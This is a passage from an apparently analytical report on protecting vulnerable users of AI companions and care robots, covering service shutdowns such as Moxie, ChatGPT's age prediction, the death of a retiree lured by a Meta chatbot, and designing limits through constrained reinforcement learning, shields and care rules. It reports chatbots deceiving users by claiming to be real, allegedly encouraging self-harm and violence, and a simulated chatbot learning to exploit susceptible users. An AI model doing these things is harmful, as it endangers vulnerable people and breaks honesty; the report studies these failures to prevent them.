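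Growing reliance on a robot can be appropriate when a person's condition is getting worse. Someone with dementia may need more reminders each month because their memory is failing, and a robot that provides them is working as intended. The same increase in someone recovering from a brain injury could mean that the robot is doing tasks the person could relearn. Assessing dependence therefore requires some idea of how the person would manage without the robot.

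### When a companion changes or disappears

An attached user can lose a companion even though the service keeps running. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recount that when the chatbot service Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users called their companions "cold" and "lobotomized". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the protests against OpenAI's removal of its model GPT-4o in August 2025.

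*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 such disruptions and analysed 19 of them using about seven million Reddit posts and comments. Software classified each post and comment for signs of distress, and the researchers compared the 90 days before a disruption with the 14 days after it. They used unrelated forums to account for events that affected everyone.

After an average disruption, the odds of a post showing signs of anxiety rose by 10.1 per cent, and the odds of it showing signs of stress rose by 5.8 per cent. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5 per cent, although the interval around that estimate includes no change. These figures are relative increases in the odds, not the percentage of users affected. Stress eased over the following days.

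Reactions were worse when a change removed or severely restricted something that sustained the relationship. The immediate rise in the odds of suicidal expression was 45.6 per cent greater after these changes than after others. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old model.

Do and colleagues could not show that the disruptions caused the distress. They included only events that had cut off all access for users or provoked a documented negative reaction, and people who post on a companion's forum are probably more attached than most users. They found no clear difference for vulnerable groups, but few of the events involved them, so the study could have missed a real difference.

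Half of the 30 disruptions had safety or compliance among their reasons, so limits meant to protect users can also distress them. Chai, a companion app, tried showing only the last 14 days of chat history, and users objected because they returned to older conversations. In late 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats, which some of them described as "absolute hell". These reactions are a reason to set limits before a bond forms where possible, and to plan the change carefully where one already exists.

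Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied how people on five Reddit forums made sense of these endings. Users who believed a change was reversible could get stuck trying to fix their companion. Those who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure. That may be because they had control, but people who were already prepared to leave would also find closure more easily.

### The closure of Moxie

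In 2020, the American company Embodied launched Moxie, a small blue robot with an animated face, for children aged 5 to 10. According to Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust*, Embodied made it specifically with autistic children in mind. Moxie told jokes, played games and chatted with children about their interests and feelings, all of which required a constant connection to an AI system on remote servers.

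In December 2024, Embodied, which made the Moxie robot for children, announced that it was closing because its lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the company expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days. Families had paid $799 for the robot, and Embodied said it could not afford refunds. It sent parents a letter to help them explain the news to their children.

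Videos soon appeared of children crying as they said goodbye. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes one owner, Heather, who asked Moxie whether she should keep it on a shelf after the shutdown. Moxie responded positively, saying "that way we can keep chatting and have fun together". A young child could take this reply as a promise, even though an adult may recognise it as a language model's mistake.

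Embodied later released OpenMoxie, software that lets a family run the robot from a computer at home. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* gave 30 January, about seven weeks after the announcement, as the latest date the company would switch off its servers. Families had to install an update before then and set up the software themselves. Embodied offered no customer support and directed them to a Reddit thread and a TikTok video for help.

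In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) analysed Embodied's public messages and users' reactions online. They conclude that the company missed opportunities to prepare users for their last interactions with the robot, and left parents to deal with the emotional and technical problems. Yang and colleagues call OpenMoxie "damage control" because it came late and was hard to install.

Do and colleagues nevertheless classify Moxie among the closures that had both adequate notice and practical support. They code each as yes or no, so a solution counts even if many families could not use it. A law that required only "notice" and "transition support" could have the same weakness.

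It is unclear how many children were badly affected, or for how long. Moxie had reached tens of thousands of American families, but when Yang and colleagues searched three social media sites, they found only 11 distinct videos about the shutdown. Parents are more likely to film a dramatic farewell than a child who is not upset. Yang and colleagues then showed four of the clips to 72 adults and asked who was responsible, which tested adults' opinions of the shutdown rather than its effect on children. Participants most often blamed the company, but many also named parents, developers or government.

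### Notice, gradual endings and continuity

Advance notice gives people time to prepare. In an experiment by a different Kim and colleagues (summarised by Do and colleagues), warning users before an AI interaction ended reduced their sense of loss, especially if they were strongly attached. In the Reddit data, however, notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, so a warning is probably not enough without practical help.

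A useful shutdown notice gives a definite date and says what will still work afterwards. Embodied first told families that its robot would stop working within days, then gave them until the end of January, so some children may have said goodbye to a robot that kept talking. For an autistic child who relies on predictability, an uncertain ending could be worse than an early one. A person with dementia may forget the announcement and be upset each time they hear it, so a carer could start replacing the robot's part in the daily routine without repeating the announcement.

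A gradual ending reduces contact in steps. Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day before it removed open-ended chat. Some teenagers still found the change very painful, and without a comparison group that lost access at once, we can't tell whether the steps helped. Designers can also make clear from the start that the relationship is temporary. Kiwi's designers did this by presenting it as a guest. Poonsiriwong and colleagues similarly designed a cloud-shaped companion with a built-in life cycle, but they have not tested it.

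The way an AI or robot says goodbye also affects how people respond. *It was Tragic* (2025) reports that people interpreted an industrial robot's shutdown movement in terms of death if the movement was badly designed. An unemotional ending is not necessarily kinder, since in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8 per cent of those who said goodbye to the coldest AI felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. A children's robot could use a short farewell, which people have written and checked in advance, to tell the child plainly that it will stop talking, without asking the child to save it.

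Continuity means preserving some of what the user valued. A company can let people export their conversations, keep an older model available for a while or make a robot work without its servers. It does not have to preserve the simulated friendship. If a child has become dependent on a robot, the robot could keep its games and familiar routines but stop saying how much it has missed the child. Some of the adults Yang and colleagues surveyed opposed continuing Moxie's service partly because they feared unhealthy dependence.

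Preserving a companion usually means preserving its memory of the user. Andriella and colleagues warn that a robot that keeps everything may rely on outdated information about someone who has changed. A family could, for example, keep a child's stories and drawings while the company deletes its estimates of the child's moods.

If a chatbot starts encouraging self-harm, its developer should stop it at once, and users who are attached to it will then need support from people. A company that runs out of money may also have to stop its service quickly, so it needs to prepare before it sells its first robot. It could test a version of the robot that runs without the company's servers and set aside money to help families install it. Embodied released OpenMoxie only after its funding had collapsed, when it could no longer offer customer support.

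## Recognising which users need limits

A limit meant only for some users works only if the system can tell who they are. A company that wants its chatbot to talk less like a friend to children, for example, first has to find out which of its users are children. Mistakes in identifying users can leave some without protection they need and restrict others unnecessarily.

This problem mostly doesn't arise with robots such as Kiwi, because researchers, therapists or parents know who will use them. A public chatbot may have millions of users whom the company has never met.

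### Five ways to find out

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A birth date, or a statement such as "I have trouble remembering things" | An age group or a setting | People lie, or don't know or accept that they have an impairment |
| Age verification | An identity document or a live photograph | A date of birth or an estimated age | Adults give up privacy, a child may get an adult to help, and the result gives no information about disability |
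| Prediction from behaviour | Topics, hours of use, age of the account | An estimate, which the company turns into a yes or no | It misses some people and wrongly flags others |
| Setting by a carer or clinician | What that person knows about the user | A list of limits | Nobody sets it, it is too strict, or the user's condition changes |
| Protective default | Nothing | The same limits for everyone, perhaps until a user shows they don't need them | It restricts many people who would have been safe without it |

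Asking users to declare their age is easy, and some children answer truthfully. Character.AI's records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, including more than 2.1 million with a declared age under 18, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which summarises a court notice from state attorneys general. The attorneys general think the company probably misclassified many other minors as adults. They also point out that its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s covers only the minors it correctly identifies.

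Adults with cognitive impairments may have no diagnosis, or may not want to disclose one to a technology company. A setting for shorter answers or regular reminders that the chatbot is an AI would let them ask for what they need without naming a condition.

Parents could also make the declaration. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes a "child flag" that a parent switches on once in the settings of a phone or computer. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content when it is on. Ambrose prefers this to age checks for everyone because chatbots would not have to collect more personal information. But the flag is voluntary, so it would not protect children whose parents never switch it on. It would also not protect a child who borrows an adult's phone. A carer could in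 principle set a similar flag for an adult with dementia. A later section discusses whether carers have the authority to do this.

A protective default avoids the need to identify anyone at the start. One example is New York's default for users not shown to be adults, described in the section on laws. The burden on users depends on the limit. Stopping a chatbot from insisting that it is human would inconvenience few people outside role-play, but switching off memory for everyone would be a much greater loss for some users.

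### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates a user's age from the age they have stated, how long the account has existed, the times of day when they are active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. The estimate can change, so an account that has been on the adult version for months may suddenly switch to the one for teenagers.

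That version, ChatGPT for Teens, dates from August 2026 and also covers anyone who gives their age as 13 to 17. It reduces content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of youth and families, who adds that the chatbot shouldn't call itself a friend.

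An adult wrongly flagged as a minor can correct the error by sending a live selfie, an identity document or both to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) reports that some adults resented having to hand over more personal details to fix the chatbot's mistake. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they pass the check, so a teenager who passed with an adult's help would probably stay in the adult version.

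OpenAI acknowledges that the system is "not perfect" but gives no error rates in these descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million young people. The figure dates from early 2026, so the system may have improved since. There is no matching figure for adults misclassified as minors. One rate means little without the other, because a company can miss fewer minors by wrongly flagging more adults.

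In September 2026, independent testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) tried to trigger the system by registering several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then writing as young adolescents. Over seven days and more than 160 chats, they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. No account moved to the teen version, even when testers said that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The stated age was evidently available to the language model, but it did not lead the age system to change the account.

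A week on a few accounts is too little to establish an error rate, particularly for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns. But OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age, and an account registered to a 19-year-old whose user claims to be 13 looks like such a case.

Identifying a user as young helps that user only if the limits work. On accounts already in the teen version, testers told ChatGPT that their friends thought they talked to it too much. It replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same words it had used before the new rules.

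### What the error rates mean for a million users

Two numbers describe how well a system recognises a group. Sensitivity is the share of people in the group whom it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. The examples below assume a hypothetical service with one million users, a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent.

| | 10% of users are minors | 1% of users are cognitively impaired |
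|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| Missed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Other users wrongly flagged | 45,000 | 49,500 |
| Total flagged | 135,000 | 58,500 |
| Share of flagged users who are not in the group | 33% | 85% |

The system is equally accurate in both columns, but a much larger share of its flags are false for cognitive impairment because the condition is rarer. Even a small error rate among the 990,000 unimpaired users produces far more flags than the 10,000 impaired users do. For the share of false flags to fall to a third, as with the minors, the system could wrongly flag only 4,500 unimpaired people, or one in 220, which is a specificity of about 99.5 per cent.

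Repeated checks make this worse. If the system reassesses everyone monthly and its mistakes are independent from month to month, 46 per cent of unimpaired users (1 − 0.95¹²) would be wrongly flagged at least once in a year. In practice, a system tends to make the same mistakes about the same people, so the true share would be lower. But a company can't check only once, because cognitive impairments change over time.

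Whether 49,500 false flags are acceptable depends on what the chatbot does after it flags someone. Most people will barely notice if it uses shorter sentences and checks that they have understood. But if it alerts a relative or blocks a purchase, it interferes with the lives of tens of thousands of adults who can decide for themselves.

### Why inferring a disability is harder to justify

An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can prove their age with a passport, but no equivalent document shows that someone is not cognitively impaired. A person could take a clinical test, but few people would do that to have a chatbot's limits removed.

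An inference about disability is also health information, possibly about a condition that the user has never disclosed or does not know about. Someone could first learn that they may have dementia because a chatbot started speaking to them differently. The company would also have a record of which users it guessed were autistic or impaired, and that record could be sold if the company failed. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. Bot Mutiny reports that the company's data include what users, including minors, told chatbots about their mental health, and that the attorneys general want everyone to have a chance to delete their data before any sale.

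The label would often help little anyway, because autistic people differ widely and the capacity of someone with dementia can vary by decision and from day to day. An autistic adult could also reasonably be insulted if a chatbot assumed they needed simpler language or more protection from persuasion.

Such an inference would also rest on weak evidence. Repeated questions and garbled sentences can come from memory loss, but also from tiredness, writing in a second language or typing on a small phone keyboard.

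The most serious objection is that the estimate could help a company exploit the people it identifies. A score for how easily someone becomes confused also indicates how easily they might be sold something. This exploitation can happen without anyone intending it, because training a chatbot on users' approval can teach it to single out susceptible users, as the simulated therapy experiment showed. A company could promise to use the score only to protect people, but the promise would be hard for outsiders to check and may not bind a buyer.

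However, a company that refuses to infer anything about its users may leave the most isolated people with the least protection. Someone with early dementia, no diagnosis and no carer will not declare a disability, and nobody will set limits for them. This is a good reason to look for protection that does not depend on a label, but given the numbers above, it does not justify guessing who is impaired.

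### Responding to signs of confusion or distress

A system can apply a limit in response to what a user has just said or done, without estimating what condition the user has. For instance, if someone asks whether it is a real person, the system could answer plainly that it is an AI and drop any role-play. If someone seems confused about where they are, it could shorten its sentences and stop suggesting that they go anywhere or buy anything. If someone shows signs of acute distress, it could refer them to a crisis line and keep the conversation out of training data.

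False alarms do less harm under these rules than under a label, because each limit is brief and fits what prompted it. A tired user loses little by getting a short, clear answer. Ding and colleagues argue more generally that a system should hold only the information about a person that it needs for an agreed purpose, track its own uncertainty and let the person correct it. Under that principle, a care robot might note that a resident has asked the date three times today and delete the note overnight, but it would not record that the resident has dementia.

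However, distress is hard to detect in practice. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents with more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's. In conversations lasting up to an hour, testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The testers then found that some of their accounts had been linked for longer than that. In separate tests lasting weeks, they received four alerts, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure.

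ChatGPT also offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although clinicians had judged that none of the prompts called for them. The system may have been reacting to the name of the condition rather than to signs of distress. Users who keep getting irrelevant referrals may stop reading them.

Some failures concerned how long a limit lasted. One tester described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but still recommended talking to an adult. Reminders to take a break appeared only in chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who sent nearly 400 prompts across several chats in three hours saw none. A limit that counts messages should therefore count them across chats, and a request to forget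 should not immediately cancel a safeguard.

In another conversation, the tester described going four days without sleep, and ChatGPT then asked which of two replies they preferred. Training on that answer would reinforce the reply preferred by someone who appeared to be losing touch with reality. OpenAI could turn off such requests without diagnosing the user, and the user would lose nothing.

All these tests used adults posing as teenagers. Signs of distress may look different in other groups. An autistic person may describe something terrible in a flat tone, or repeat a phrase for comfort when nothing is wrong. Someone with dementia may be calm and friendly while believing something false, so a distress detector would miss them.

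### The man who set out to meet a Meta chatbot

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, died in March 2025 after a fall on his way to meet a woman who was actually a Meta chatbot. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using interviews with the family and the full chat transcript.

Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017 and never regained his mental focus, according to his family. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

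On Facebook Messenger, Wongbandue came across "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The chats began with a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. Wongbandue told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused. He never asked for romantic role-play, but the chatbot flirted with him, proposed a meeting and supplied an address in New York with a door code. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it answered, "I'm REAL".

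His wife, his daughter and the police failed to talk him out of the trip. He fell near a university car park while hurrying to the train, and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on the death, and Horwitz reported no lawsuit over it. Meta's internal rules at the time did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real or proposing to meet them.

Most methods of recognising users who need limits would have missed him. An age check would have confirmed that he was an adult, and he had no diagnosis to declare. His family might have set limits if they had known about the chatbot, but they discovered it only the day after his fall. The whole exchange was about a thousand words long, so a system that looks for long-term patterns would have had very little evidence.

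A limit triggered by his own words would have had a better chance of working. He mentioned his stroke and his confusion, and he asked whether the chatbot was real, a question that should always get an honest answer. His daughter thought that he would probably have been deterred if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. That is plausible but unprovable, especially since the people closest to him could not change his mind once he had decided to go. A simpler rule would have forbidden the chatbot from claiming to be human or inviting anyone to an address. Such a rule protects every user, so Meta would not have needed to recognise that he was vulnerable.

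### The Texas lawsuit over an autistic teenager

On 9 December 2024, two families filed a *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) in a federal court in Texas. They sued Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), its two founders, Google and Google's parent company. The children were J.F., aged 17, and B.R., aged 11. J.F.'s mother told a Senate subcommittee that he is autistic (A.F., 2025, *Testimony of A.F*).

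J.F. started using Character.AI in April 2023, at 15, according to PhilSTAR Life's *Mother sues Character.AI for telling teenage son with autism to self-harm* (2024). The complaint alleges that one chatbot described harming itself and feeling better for it. According to Tech Policy Press, it also alleges that chatbots convinced J.F. that his parents' screen-time limits were serious child abuse, and suggested that killing his parents might be a reasonable response. Michigan Public (2024) reported Google's response that it and Character.AI are separate companies.

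These remain allegations. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the Texas case and several others, on undisclosed terms that judges still had to approve. The settlements would end the cases without a court deciding whether the claims are true. Character Technologies has since filed for bankruptcy, but CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that it will keep operating while it seeks a sale.

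If the complaint is accurate, recognising J.F.'s age could have helped only if Character.AI had stricter rules for minors. The company had many accounts with declared ages under 18, but it did not remove open-ended chat for them until late 2025, so a correct age in 2023 would not have triggered that restriction.

A chatbot should not encourage self-harm or violence with any user, so recognising J.F.'s autism would have added little. It might have mattered for subtler questions, such as how abruptly the app should change or end a character he had grown used to. A limit triggered by the conversation could have applied as soon as self-harm came up or J.F. complained about his parents' rules, provided the system detected it. His parents had already limited his screen time, and the alleged messages turned him against that limit. A carer's setting can restrict when a child uses a chatbot, but it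 offers little protection if the chatbot can still tell the child that the carer is abusive.

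## How limits on adaptation can be written

A company needs only one sentence to forbid a chatbot from claiming to be human. Limits on adaptation take more work to write, because the designer has to restrict behaviour the system has not yet developed. Designers usually set boundaries in advance and let the system learn only within them.

### What a limit can restrict

A limit can apply to any of five parts of adaptation. The examples here are for a robot that reminds someone to eat, drink and take medicine.

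| What the limit restricts | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The robot may use only 20 sentences that people have checked | Which sentence it uses, and how often |
| Information | It may use the time and the medication record, but not its guess about the person's mood | What it does with the permitted information |
| Reward | It earns nothing for long conversations | Conversations may still grow longer as a side effect |
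| Speed and total amount of change | It may move a reminder by 5 minutes a week and 30 minutes in all | Whether the move helps |
| Conditions for stopping | It stops prompting after two refusals and tells a carer | What it does before the second refusal |

One limit is rarely enough. Rewarding a robot only when the person takes their tablets is sensible, but the robot could still learn that frightening the person works best, so the designer also has to restrict what it says. Kiwi's design combined a short list of actions with a reward that did not count affection or time spent. It had no limit on total change and hardly needed one, because with only five levels and four hints its behaviour could not change much.

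### Limiting average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning builds limits into training. The designer assigns a cost to each kind of event the system should avoid, such as an episode of distress. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep every expected cost at or below a threshold:

maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to Jᵢ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ, for every cost i

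| Symbol | Meaning | For the reminder robot |
|---|---|---|
| π | The policy | The rule for when and how to remind |
| t | The number of the step, starting at 0 | One decision after another |
| sₜ, aₜ | The situation and the action at step t | Tablets are due; the robot repeats the reminder |
| r | The reward for that step | One point if the person takes the tablets |
| cᵢ | The cost of type i for that step | One for each episode of distress |
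| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1, which makes later steps count for less | How much next month matters compared with today |
| Σ, E | The sum over all steps, and the average over everything that might happen | – |
| J, Jᵢ | The total expected reward, and the total expected cost of type i | Tablets taken; episodes of distress |
| dᵢ | The threshold for cost i | The most distress the designer will accept |

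These averages depend on how people react as well as on the policy. The full definition in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore includes the probability that one situation leads to another and the probability that the system starts in each situation. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives each kind of unsafe behaviour its own cost function and threshold, so a designer could limit distress and night-time interruptions separately.

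Software often solves the problem by turning the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. With one cost, J_C, and one threshold, d, it scores each policy by

J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

where λ is the weight of the penalty and is never negative. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that λ tends to rise while the policy breaks the limit and to fall while the policy keeps to it.

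Suppose a gentle style of reminding earns 6 points and causes 0.2 episodes of distress a month, while an insistent style earns 10 points and causes 1.5 episodes. The limit is 0.5 episodes. When the penalty weight λ is 2, the insistent style scores 8 and the gentle style 6.6, so the robot uses the insistent style. This breaks the limit, so λ rises. When λ reaches 4, the insistent style scores 6 and the gentle style 7.2, so the robot switches to the gentle style. If λ had been fixed at 2, the robot would have kept using the insistent style indefinitely.

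The weight rises only after the policy has broken the limit, so some people may be distressed before the robot learns to stop, unless it trains on simulated users. The limit also permits some distress. In this example, the policy with the highest reward that still meets the limit mixes the two styles and insists about 23 per cent of the time, which brings average distress up to exactly 0.5.

Nothing in the formula makes the system share out the distress evenly. Suppose a company has 100 users and allows an average of 0.5 episodes each per month. Five users have ten episodes and the other 95 have none:

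(5 × 10 + 95 × 0) / 100 = 0.5

The system meets its limit even though five people become distressed roughly every three days. Training could produce such a pattern. The simulated therapy chatbot, for example, learned to harm only its "gameable" users.

Discounting can hide harm too. If γ is 0.9 for each daily session, an episode 20 days after the first session counts for about 12 per cent as much as one in the first session (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Dependence takes time to develop, so a discounted limit is least sensitive when dependence is most likely to appear. Counting every episode equally over a fixed period, as in the example with 100 users, avoids this problem.

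### Limits for each user and for each action

A per-user limit applies the threshold to each person separately. The system would then break the limit for the five distressed users, even if the other 95 were calm. The company does not have to know whether any of them is autistic or has dementia, which is a considerable advantage because such guesses are unreliable.

The limit is hard to check for a single user because one person supplies little data. A user whose true average is 0.5 episodes a month will have none in most months and occasionally two. If episodes occur independently, a rule that pauses adaptation after two episodes in a month will pause it for about 9 per cent of such users each month, even though they are within the limit. The rule will almost certainly pause adaptation for a user who averages ten. Detecting that user justifies some unnecessary short pauses for others, but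 it might not justify unnecessary automatic calls to relatives.

A limit on total distress can also permit a day of severe distress if the rest of the month is calm. A limit on peak distress would apply to the worst moment instead of the total. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* studies this kind of limit.

Some actions are bad enough that a system should never try them, even once. For these, a designer can add a filter, often called a shield, between the learning system and the user:

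1. The learning system proposes an action.
2. The shield compares the action and the current situation with a written specification.
3. If the specification permits the action, the system carries it out.
4. If not, the shield blocks the action and the system does something permitted instead.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to generate shields, which are filters that restrain a learning system, automatically from rules about sequences of events. One such rule might limit a robot to three reminders an hour. The shield does not depend on how the learning system works, so a simple shield can restrain a complicated learner. Shielding improved learning in most of the paper's experiments, but none of them involved vulnerable users.

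A shield's main drawback, acknowledged in the paper, is that it needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. A robot can check its volume, the time or whether it is about to place an order much more easily than it can check whether a sentence will frighten someone. A shield for a language model usually has to rely on another model to judge meaning, and the judge in the simulated booking experiment missed many replies that misled users. Shields therefore work best when the designer first narrows the choices, for example by letting the robot select from sentences that have already been checked.

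### Care rules with exceptions

Many rules in care stop applying when something more important comes up. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules put these in a form that carers can read and software can follow. Each one states what a robot should do in a given situation, followed by exceptions that begin with "unless".

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine of these rules for a robot that supports people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. One applies during exercise sessions. If the patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions:

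- If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they are and what they would like, such as a longer rest.
- If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

Later exceptions take priority over earlier ones. De Sanctis and colleagues designed the sequence so that the robot tries encouragement before it checks for physical problems, which avoids needless interruptions. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program. This order might suit a patient who can say that something hurts, but it may need to change for someone with dementia or limited speech, because the robot could encourage them to continue through pain.

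When tested in simulation and on a real robot, the software enforced the rules with negligible delay. The rules are separate from the robot's main program, so developers can add or remove one without rewriting the rest.

#### How conflicts come to light

Rules that look sensible separately can be impossible to obey together. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give an example from ALMI, a prototype robot for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments who lives at home. Two of its rules are, in plain words:

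- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When the person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call during those four minutes.

If the person falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds 30 seconds later, the robot has to break either the smoke rule or the fall rule. The smoke rule requires a call within two and a half minutes of the fall, but the fall rule forbids one until four minutes have passed.

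Software can translate the rules into a formal language and search for sequences of events in which two rules clash. Another method checks the whole set of rules against two lists, one of things that must never happen and one of things the robot must remain able to do. It can find rules that fail to prevent a harm and rules that prevent something necessary.

For ALMI, the second method revealed a more serious mistake. The robot would never call for help for an unresponsive person, because that person could not agree to the call. Calinescu and colleagues corrected the exception to apply only if the person is responsive and does not agree. The robot then needs a new ability to check whether the person is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. They also shortened the ban on calling to one minute, which leaves time to respond to the smoke alarm.

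The shorter ban protects a clear refusal of help for only one minute, after which the revised rule no longer forbids a call. An exception for smoke alone would have resolved the conflict without weakening the right to refuse in every other case. When software finds a conflict like this, people still have to decide which value should take priority.

#### Rules about adaptation itself

Most of these rules concern what a robot does for its user, but some concern how the system changes. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule that a health monitor must explain any adaptation within two minutes. A person with memory loss may soon forget the explanation, so they may also need a written record that they and a carer can consult.

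Two of the same monitor's rules conflict over privacy. One requires it to notify a carer if the user asks to stop monitoring while their health risk is high. The other blocks the notification if the user asks for privacy and does not consent to it. Silva Junior and colleagues want the people affected to settle such conflicts and record their reasons. They treat safety as non-negotiable, and autonomy, privacy and fairness as values that people may trade off within bounds. That division is debatable for users whose carers can easily outvote them. A care home resident, for example, might reasonably want "no camera in the bathroom" to be a hard limit.

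Written rules also depend on words that a robot has to turn into measurements. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a rule that a care robot should open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why. If the undressed user is "highly distressed", the robot should open them anyway. The robot can apply this exception only if someone has decided how much distress counts as high and how to detect it.

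### Adaptation budgets and rollback

A system can obey every rule about single actions and still end up far from where it started. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, writing about aged care, call for systems to publish "explicit adaptation budgets" and ways to roll changes back safely. They do not define a budget, but a reasonable interpretation is a limit on how fast and how far a setting may move from an approved starting point:

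|xₙ − xₙ₋₁| ≤ s and |xₙ − x₀| ≤ B

Here xₙ is the setting after n updates, x₀ is the approved setting, s is the largest permitted step and B is the largest permitted distance from the approved setting. If a robot may move a reminder by 5 minutes a week and has no other limit, an 8 o'clock breakfast reminder could arrive after midday within a year (52 × 5 = 260 minutes). If B is 30 minutes, the reminder can never move past 8.30.

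A budget of this form still allows the reminder to move back and forth between 7.30 and 8.30 for months. For an autistic child or a person with dementia who relies on routine, these changes could be worse than keeping either time. A designer can prevent them by also limiting the total movement, or by allowing only one change a month.

Budgets are harder to set for a language model, because no single number describes its manner. A developer could ask the model the same test questions after each update and measure how much its answers have changed, for example in warmth or agreement with false claims. The budget would then limit only the changes those questions detect.

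Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend rolling a system back to a stable baseline when adaptation harms its performance or the user's safety or comfort. They also recommend logging when personalisation was on, paused or reversed, and running simple tests of whether it is causing more false alarms or making the user less comfortable.

Restoring the old settings may not be enough. If the system keeps the data that produced the unwanted behaviour, it may learn that behaviour again, so it should stop learning until someone has found the cause. The old settings can also be out of date. If a person's dementia has progressed since a carer approved the original number of reminders, restoring that number could leave the person with too little help. Rollback is also another change that the user has to get used to.

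### Plans for changing medical devices

Regulators of medical devices already have a format for stating in advance how a product may change. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again for each one. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan for a device with AI software should have three parts:

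- A description of the changes, including whether software makes them automatically, how often, and whether they apply to every device or only to one clinic or patient.
- A protocol for making and testing the changes, with standards for success set beforehand.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

The guidance suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for automatic updates. If a change fails its tests and they cannot resolve the failure, they should record the failure and not make the change. The guidance also covers whether there is a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, and how manufacturers will notice changes in performance for particular groups of patients, since an average can hide harm to a minority.

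One example in the guidance is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain it with more data to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer may release the new version only if false alarms fall significantly and the software still detects instability as well as the original device, within a margin set in advance.

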